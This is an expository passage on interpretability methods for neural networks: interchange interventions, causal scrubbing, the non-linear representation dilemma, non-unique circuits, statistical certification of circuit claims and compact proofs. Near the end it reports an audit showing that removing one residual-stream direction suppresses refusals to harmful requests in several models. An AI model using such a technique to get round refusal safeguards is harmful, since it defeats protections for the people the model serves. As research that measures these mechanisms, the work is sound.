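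Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The right answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With eight dimensions for each check, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a network 16 neurons wide. The best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object got 52%, about chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so they are probably slightly too high.

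Their second experiment shows that an algorithm can score perfectly even when the label on one of its variables is misleading. They used a BERT model that judges whether, for example, a sentence about a taxi entails the same sentence about a car. Their algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. Together, the two variables reached 100% in layer 9. They then found that they could split the "entailment" subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace stored the two words rather than a judgement about whether one entails the other. The same check on the equality network gave about 51%, which is good evidence that the smaller network had computed whether the objects matched.

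### Resampling what should not matter

IIA measures whether the output changes when the algorithm predicts a change. *Causal scrubbing* tests the opposite prediction, that some changes inside the network should make no difference. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

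Suppose again that the first unit of an adding network matters only through $a+b$, and the second only through $c$. On the input (1, 2, 3), we should then be able to replace the first unit's value with its value on (3, 0, 8), which has the same $a+b$, and the second unit's value with its value on (5, 9, 3), which has the same $c$, without changing the output. The $a+b$ network still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. The $b+c$ network gets $a = 3$ from the first replacement and $b+c = 12$ from the second, so it outputs 15.

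Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that a hypothesis permits, choosing the substitute inputs at random, and measures how much of the network's performance survives. The usual score compares three losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unaltered network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when its outputs are unrelated to the inputs. A score of 100% means that the replacements did not increase the average loss. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* series applied the method to the induction behaviour of a small language model and to a network that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced.

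A low score is strong evidence that the hypothesis has left out something important. A high score is less informative, because a vague hypothesis can also get one. For example, the hypothesis that the whole network matters for the whole input permits no replacements, so it scores 100%. The score doesn't reflect how specific a hypothesis is, so among hypotheses with similar scores, the more specific one is more impressive. The score is also an average, so a hypothesis can score well and still be wrong about rare inputs.

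### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues pointed out that any invertible, differentiable function would work in principle, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in this general form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved, under five premises, that if we allow every such function, the test becomes trivial for almost any network that solves its task.

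1. *The possible inputs are countable.* This holds for text, because every input is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. *Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.* Sutter and colleagues prove that this is true of a transformer with random weights, with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. In a small trained network they found no two identical activations among 1,280,000 random inputs.
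3. *At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.* This can fail when the vocabulary is very large compared with the activations, but existing evidence suggests that language models can produce nearly all their tokens.
4. *The network is large enough for the algorithm.* It needs enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and at least one spare dimension in each layer.
5. *The network solves the task.* It must already agree with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

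If all five conditions hold, then any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which it matches the network after every possible swap, giving an IIA of exactly 100%.

The $b+c$ network helps to show why. In the form described above, it fails the second premise because (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give hidden values of 1 and 5. No map could recover $a+b$ from those values, because $a+b$ is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. Adding a third unit that stores $b$ and has no effect on the output gives every input its own activation, while the network still adds $b$ and $c$ before adding $a$.

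Next, we choose a map that turns each activation into new coordinates, each of which identifies the entire input. This is possible because a single real number can encode the whole input. We label one coordinate "$a+b$", which is defensible because $a+b$ can be worked out from it, though so can everything else about the input. When the experimenter swaps this coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into an activation, and so far nothing determines which one, so we can pick any unused activation that makes the network answer 12. Doing the same for every other pair of base and source inputs gives a perfect score.

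Such a map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output, so the test doesn't show how the network adds numbers on its own.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A lookup table that exists in theory might be impossible to learn in practice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested something similar in 2023 by running DAS on untrained networks. The IIA stayed at chance for small networks, which they took as reassurance that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. But it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, which suggests that a flexible enough search can find ways to steer a network that has learned nothing.

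Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network. The IIA for the equality algorithms was nearly perfect in every layer with this map, whereas with rotations it fell sharply by the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores those variables there. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, the most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

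They then turned to the indirect-object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second name in the sentence. A flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly to *untrained* models of every size. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, even though the model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 steps.

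The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these last results may seem to go beyond it. They probably arise because IIA counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and a network that fails the task gives its usual wrong answer. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the right answer.

One algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first object's identity, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The flexible map never got past 55%, even on the 1,280,000 swaps used to train it. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to fit the full lookup table. So the theorem's claim about *any* algorithm doesn't automatically apply to maps that people can train. But some of these maps did succeed on networks that could not do the task,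 so a high IIA can't support an algorithm unless we know which maps the experimenter allowed.

### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The linear score stayed close to the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy as training went on, which we would hope to see if the map were finding structure that training had created.

A network might store some variables nonlinearly, and a test that allows only linear maps would then wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found curved arrangements in language models, including days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Not all of these are counterexamples, since a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can still isolate. Still, a test that assumes linearity can't also be evidence that networks store variables linearly. Sutter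 and colleagues thought their own results suggested linear storage in this case, but said they couldn't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

Linear maps can also fit the wrong algorithm. In the $b+c$ network with its extra unit, the three hidden values are $a$, $b+c$ and $b$. Adding the third value to the first gives $a+b$, and subtracting it from the second gives $c$. If we use these two results and $b$ as the new coordinates, swapping the first coordinate always produces the answer the $a+b$ hypothesis predicts. The map is linear and invertible, but the network adds $b$ to $c$ and never uses the separate copy of $b$. DAS would not find this map because it is not a rotation. Even so, Sutter and colleagues report that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the linear map too may have learned some of the task.

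Another response is to test the map on new inputs. A lookup table has no entries for these, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on swaps held out from the map's training, and untrained models still passed, so testing on new but similar inputs isn't enough. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. This is a much better test, because an algorithm for finding the indirect object shouldn't depend on which names appear. But a failure is harder to interpret, because a map that is right for the original names may have been trained on too few examples to generalize.

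Researchers can also limit the map's complexity. An eight-layer map fitted the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, but one-layer and two-layer maps gave perfect scores only later in training. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, applied Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation to causal abstraction. A similar control would fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. By that measure, the eight-layer map's near-perfect score on the trained model is almost no evidence that the model implements the algorithm, because the map scores just as well on the untrained copy.

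There is no accepted way to weigh accuracy against complexity. The probing debate never produced one, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Even with an agreed limit on complexity, several algorithms can fit the same network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found. An IIA figure means little unless the paper also reports the kind of map, how different the test inputs were from the training inputs, and the score on an untrained network.

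### When a swap uses the wrong pathway

Even a rotation can mislead when the algorithm is correct. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping part of an activation can produce the predicted change in the answer by activating a *dormant parallel pathway*, which the network does not normally use for that purpose.

For example, suppose a network computes $a+b+c$ and has three hidden units. The first stores $a+b$, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always zero on real inputs, but adding 1 to it would raise the output by 2. The third also stores $a+b$, and the network uses it to compute the output. The output is therefore twice the second unit, plus the third, plus $c$.

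Suppose a base input has a total of 3 and a source input has a total of 9. Their first two units are (3, 0) and (9, 0). Swapping only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between these two units adds 3 to each, so the base becomes (6, 3). The second unit is now active and adds 6 to the output, while the third unit still contributes 3. The output is 9 + $c$, the same as if the network had received the source's total.

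The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal direction gets an IIA of 100%. An experimenter would conclude that the network stores the total in that direction and uses it from there. This is partly right about storage, since the direction does vary with the total, but wrong about use, because on ordinary inputs the network takes the total from the third unit. The swap combines information that the network doesn't use with a unit that normally does nothing.

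In this example, swapping each unit separately exposes the mistake. Swapping the first or second unit alone has no effect, because nothing downstream depends on the first and the second is zero in both runs. A direction that works only by combining two such parts is suspicious, especially since swapping the third unit alone gives the right answer. The parts are harder to separate in a large language model, because researchers don't know in advance which directions have no effect on the later layers.

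Makelov and colleagues argued that a successful subspace swap needs further evidence before anyone treats the subspace as the place where the network stores a feature. They did not conclude that researchers should stop swapping subspaces. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap rather than from a basic flaw in the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause.

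The point about definitions is fair. In the example, changing the diagonal direction reliably changes the output by the right amount, so someone who wants to control the network could use it. But someone who wants to know how the network adds numbers when nobody interferes would get the wrong answer. For that purpose, the swap should count as a failure even though its IIA is perfect.

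## Several explanations for one network, and what experiments can settle

When two rival explanations both pass a test, we can't use that test to choose between them. Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*: a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Weighing a packed suitcase, for example, never identifies the weight of the empty suitcase, however many times you repeat the measurement. Maxime Méloux and three colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation passes the chosen test.

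### When explanations conflict

Two explanations of the same component can both be true if they describe it at different levels of detail, as "this head copies names" and "this head raises the logit of *Mary*" do. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about which algorithm the network runs or which part of it carries out a step.

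They looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of these had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of the two inputs is on. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They tried every circuit, kept those that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are on". A reading passed if it was consistent, meaning that each neuron's value always matched what its gate would give for the neurons feeding it.
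- *Algorithm first.* They wrote down an algorithm for XOR, tried every group of neurons as the site for each of its variables, and measured IIA.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 readings in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not identify a unique circuit, a unique reading of a given circuit, a unique algorithm, or a unique location for a given algorithm.

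The paper's appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, and two of them show how one neuron can appear to do two jobs. The circuit's first layer has two neurons, here called P and Q. Both are most active when neither input is on, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. Treating such a neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a cut-off above which it counts as "on". For P, a cut-off of −0.003 gives "not both inputs", and 0.321 gives "neither input". For Q, the corresponding cut-offs are 0.230 and 0.693.

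| Inputs on | Activation of P and Q | P means "not both", Q means "neither" | P means "neither", Q means "not both" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | P on, Q on | P on, Q on | No |
| One | Middle | P on, Q off | P off, Q on | Yes |
| Both | Low | P off, Q off | P off, Q off | No |

If P means "not both" and Q means "neither", the rule is to answer "yes" when P is on and Q is off. If the two neurons' meanings are swapped, the rule is to answer "yes" when Q is on and P is off. Both rules always give the right answer.

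Swapping one activation would expose a mistake here. Suppose we run the network with both inputs on, but replace P's activation with its value from a run with both inputs off. P is now high and Q is still low, so P counts as on and Q as off under either pair of cut-offs. One rule predicts "yes" and the other "no", so at least one of them must be wrong. The consistency test doesn't detect this mistake because it uses only combinations of activations that occur on ordinary inputs.

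The results of swaps can also be consistent with more than one algorithm. The table below shows an invented network with three neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second. In the second layer, "any" adds up the three first-layer neurons, and "both again" copies the first-layer neuron "both". The output is "any" minus "both again", and the answer is "yes" if the output is above 0.5.

| Input A | Input B | Only A | Only B | Both | Any | Both again | Output |
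|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm checks whether only A is on and whether only B is on, and answers "yes" if either is true. We can test this by running the network on (1, 1) and copying in "only A" from a run on (1, 0). "Any" becomes 2 and the output becomes 1, so the network answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. A different algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and answers "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. Copying "any" from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) makes the output 0, as this algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass for each of their variables on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so both have an IIA of 100%.

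These two algorithms count as incompatible under the definition above because they solve XOR through different intermediate steps. But a full explanation of the network would include both sets of steps, carried out one layer after the other. The dormant pathway in the previous section is a more serious conflict, because one of the two locations with a perfect IIA was wrong.

The large totals therefore include some disagreements that hardly matter. In the circuit with P and Q, four of the 24 readings match on what P and Q each do, and differ only in what later neurons would do with combinations of signals that no input produces.

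Still, the number of explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and his colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because there were too many large circuits to check them all. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to map an algorithm onto the network.

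XOR allows unusually many explanations because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from the random noise added to them. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. A language model might have fewer rival explanations because it has to do far more with its components, but a network larger than the XOR ones, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

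### Many circuits in Pythia

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a circuit search and check whether it keeps finding the same one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word. Each prompt contained five arbitrary words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, after which the model should output the target. This rule works for any words, so the researchers could choose words that were more or less common in the training data without changing the task.

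The study used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three separate sets of prompts for each. It ran ACDC, a standard automatic method, on every set. For each connection between attention heads and MLPs, ACDC replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the model's output barely changes. Running it on all 15 sets in five models produced 75 circuits.

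Most of the variation between the circuits for rare and common words came from the search itself rather than from word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either, while two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added the ones unique to a single band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

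This was visible only under a stricter evaluation than usual. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of the shared connections by up to 85 percentage points, which made an incomplete circuit look almost complete.

A search that never detects real differences would also make all circuits look interchangeable. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where an opening token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used mainly attention heads for one rule and MLPs for the other. In these six models, the circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule. Adding the connections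 specific to one rule did not help on the other.

They concluded that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation, and that ACDC in effect picks one of many valid circuits. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, supported this. In both tasks, a difference between two circuits' connections was poor evidence that their mechanisms differed.

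The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92% right on more common words, but circuits found with common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. This is plausible, and the pattern did not appear in subject–verb agreement, where the circuits did not differ in size. The models also reached their answer in later layers when the words were rare, and the researchers could not identify why.

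One of their supporting tests is weaker than it looks. They swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and every model except the smallest gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But this figure comes from the layer where swapping worked best, which in the 410-million-parameter model was layer 23 of 24. By then the activation may already contain the chosen word, so the swap shows that the models store their answers in a common format but gives little evidence of how they found those answers.

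The Pythia results concern a milder kind of non-uniqueness than the P and Q example. Nearly all of the heads that do the copying (previous-token and induction heads) were in the part that the circuits share. A person would probably describe most of the 75 circuits in the same words, even though their connections differ. The experiment varied the circuit but not the algorithm, so it remains open whether a language model also has many incompatible *algorithms* that pass the usual tests.

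### What it takes to settle a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a general account of which narrower claims an experiment could still settle if many explanations can pass. It treats an experiment as a series of trials, each of which intervenes on the network and records an observation. A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when the results are strong enough to assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs.

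Let $\theta$ be the network's true mechanism, and let $\theta'$ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. The theory depends on one quantity, the information distance:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

Here $a$ is a type of trial, $w_a$ is the share of trials devoted to it, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of its possible outcomes. The KL term measures how much evidence an average trial provides for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The formula uses the false alternative that is hardest to tell apart from the truth when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible.

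If $D^*$ is zero, more data won't help. Even a true claim will then get a certificate with probability at most $\alpha$, the same limit that applies to false ones. If $D^*$ is positive, it is possible to certify the claim, but any rule that is sure to succeed needs at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ gets smaller.

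The two adding networks from the previous section are an example. For the claim that a network adds $a$ and $b$ first, $D^*$ is zero if the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs, but positive if the experimenter can also swap activations. He and colleagues built a similar pair from noisy units, one network with feedback loops and one without. The two had identical input–output behaviour at a particular delay, but recording just one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

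To see what certification costs, suppose someone claims that swapping a particular set of heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. Each trial is a success or a failure. If the true success rate is $p$, the hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%, which gives

$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{0.9} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.1}.$$

For a hypothetical success rate of 95%, this is $0.0514 - 0.0347 = 0.0167$. If the error probability is 5%, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, so the experimenter needs at least $3.00/0.0167 \approx 180$ swaps on average. The table repeats this calculation for other success rates.

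| True success rate | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90% | 0 | impossible, since the claim is false |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap means certifying the claim takes about four times as much work, so a claim can be true but impractical to establish.

### Certified claims about language models

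He and his colleagues applied the theory to the indirect-object task. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and copied the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token from one prompt to the other. The copying succeeded if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt the outputs came from. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which copying succeeds at a rate above a chosen threshold.

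The comparison covers GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture, which share a training recipe and differ from each other only in their random seed. The table shows the most successful pairs and triples of heads, and the median number of swaps needed to certify each model's circuit size as an upper limit at a 90% threshold.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best two heads | Best three heads | Circuit size | Swaps to certify |
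|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 656 |

All six models are almost perfect at the task, so you can't tell from their accuracy that GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two. The circuit size also depends on the threshold. At 95%, two of the five seed models need a third head. One model went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

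The three heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. That circuit had to perform the task without the rest of the model, but a swap leaves everything else running, so a few heads can redirect the answer while later heads operate as usual.

To test whether a circuit's success rate meets a threshold, researchers often estimate the rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate is high enough. This is risky when there are many candidate circuits, because the best score is probably partly due to luck. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method accepted 38% of the false claims with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 attempts.

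For larger models, the researchers could not calculate the right answers in advance. They audited seven models trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. They then recorded each claim and the number of swaps they expected it to need, and tested it on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of swaps fell within the predicted range.

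The 220 successes are evidence that the method works, especially since every certified set also cleared its threshold on a separate sample of prompts. They don't mean that 99% of published circuit claims would pass an audit, because the pilot had already selected claims that were likely to be true, and the team tested only those it expected to fit within its budget.

One successful example can show that a small set of heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set would do requires evidence against every smaller set. On questions about capital cities, it took 100 swaps to certify that three heads were enough in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 331,000 to rule out every pair. Together, these results showed that the model needs exactly three heads. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needs exactly two, although both models got every test question right.

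Each of these certificates covers a precise statement, such as "some set of at most three heads, when swapped at the last token, changes the answer as predicted on more than 90% of prompt pairs from these templates". The certificates don't cover other kinds of prompts or imply that the set is unique. A swap that works through a dormant pathway could also receive one.

They also don't cover claims about meaning, such as "these heads find the repeated name". To certify that claim, we would first have to specify which mechanisms would make it false. For example, we would have to decide whether it is false if the heads record the name's position instead, or if they find the repeated name only in English text. Until we decide, we have no set of false alternatives from which to measure $D^*$.

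In their audit of refusals, He and colleagues certified for five of the models that removing one direction from the residual stream prevents more than 90% of refusals to harmful requests. These models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards. A program counted a reply as a refusal if its first twelve tokens contained a refusal phrase. This is strong evidence that the direction controls whether those phrases appear, but the certificate would be equally valid whether the direction represented "this request is harmful", "I should decline", or something with no short name.

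### Accepting several explanations or tightening the test

One response to non-uniqueness is to accept it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* draws a comparison with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. If several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and let us control it, we might not need to choose between them either, at least if we judge explanations by their usefulness.

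The comparison works only for explanations that agree about every relevant experiment. The two readings of P and Q predict different answers after a swap that anyone with access to the network could perform, so at least one of those predictions is false. The Pythia circuits are closer to the physics case if the question is how the model copies words, but not if it is whether a particular connection matters. About 90% of the connections unique to one band appeared in only one of the three searches on that band.

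The alternative is to tighten the test. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, since this didn't single out one explanation even in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network, with causal evidence that whatever it leaves out doesn't matter. They also recommend combining several kinds of test, which makes sense because a swap can distinguish between two explanations that the consistency test can't.

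Stricter tests have drawbacks, though. Ruling out every pair of heads in one model took hundreds of thousands of swaps, and the number of possible sets grows rapidly with their size. Requiring a unique explanation could also lead us to reject good ones, because a network with redundant pathways may have several circuits that can each produce the behaviour.

It seems best to tighten the test if the surviving explanations disagree about something that matters, and otherwise to claim only what they share. For P and Q, the shared claim is that both neurons become less active as more inputs turn on, and that the later layers can use the pair to recognise when exactly one input is on. Finding out which neuron means "neither" requires running the swap.

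## Proof and description length as measures of an explanation

Besides swapping activations, we can judge an explanation by using it to calculate how the network behaves. If we know how a network adds numbers, we should be able to calculate how often it gets the sum right with far less computation than running it on every possible input. An explanation that doesn't reduce the computation needed adds little to the raw weights.

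### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a transformer small enough to check completely. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as (5, 60, 12, 58), and must output the largest. It has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and these got 99.92% of inputs right on average.

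The copies all work in much the same way. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position or which number comes last. The head then copies what it attends to. In the example, 60 gets about 92% of the attention and 58 gets nearly all the rest. Even on (60, 59, 59, 59), the three 59s together get slightly less attention than the 60.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. Each proof combines a program that calculates $b$ from the weights with a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the real accuracy of any network of this design. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee. If attention did not rise with size, the program would return a low $b$. They scored each proof on its length, measured by the number of arithmetic operations the program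 performs, and on how close $b$ came to the real accuracy.

Running the network on all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million inputs gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. At the other extreme, no computation is needed to prove that the accuracy is at least 0%. The table shows three of the 102 strategies they tried.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
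|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into separate paths | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The compute needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so if no single other number can make the network give the wrong answer, no mixture of them can either. The sub-cubic proof also relies on small numbers getting little attention. It treats all numbers well below the maximum as one case and assumes their worst-case effect.

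The proofs that used more of the explanation were generally shorter. Among the shorter proofs, networks that matched the explanation more closely also had tighter guarantees, although even in the clearest case the closeness of the match accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it can grade a mechanistic explanation from any source on both accuracy and simplicity.

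The grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. Leaving out one algebraic trick lowered the sub-cubic guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, with the same networks, the same explanation and about the same number of operations. A weak guarantee is therefore only modest evidence against an explanation. The method has no rule for weighing its two scores against each other, so we can't use it to decide whether the cubic or the sub-cubic proof reflects the better explanation.

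### Errors with no pattern

The sub-cubic proof loses almost 30 percentage points even though the explanation is nearly right. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, for example, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. That part would count as irrelevant in an ordinary ablation. But a proof must hold even if everything left unexplained takes its most damaging possible value, unless someone shows why it can't.

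These worst cases add up quickly. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically sum to about +10 or −10, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that produce the attention scores, the worst-case limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call this problem *structureless noise* and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with many layers.

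The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), it proposed *heuristic explanations* instead. This kind of explanation treats parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and it gives a best estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved it.

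ARC made a heuristic explanation for the same largest-of-four task, and its estimates were much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. But an estimate can be badly wrong if there is a pattern nobody has noticed.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also proposed a single score for heuristic explanations, which it calls *surprise accounting*:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

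We measure both terms in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten. The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation needs and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how much luck it would still take to produce the behaviour. These terms play the same roles as a proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee, but we can add them because they share a unit.

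ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Each half of the circuit passes the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates among them, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

The two-input circuit (a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b) shows why. The second half is true exactly when the first half is false, so one of them is always true. ARC's circuit also consists of a random half and its negation. Swapping every AND with an OR and flipping the inputs negates a half, and the table shows how the score changes as someone gradually notices this.

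| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

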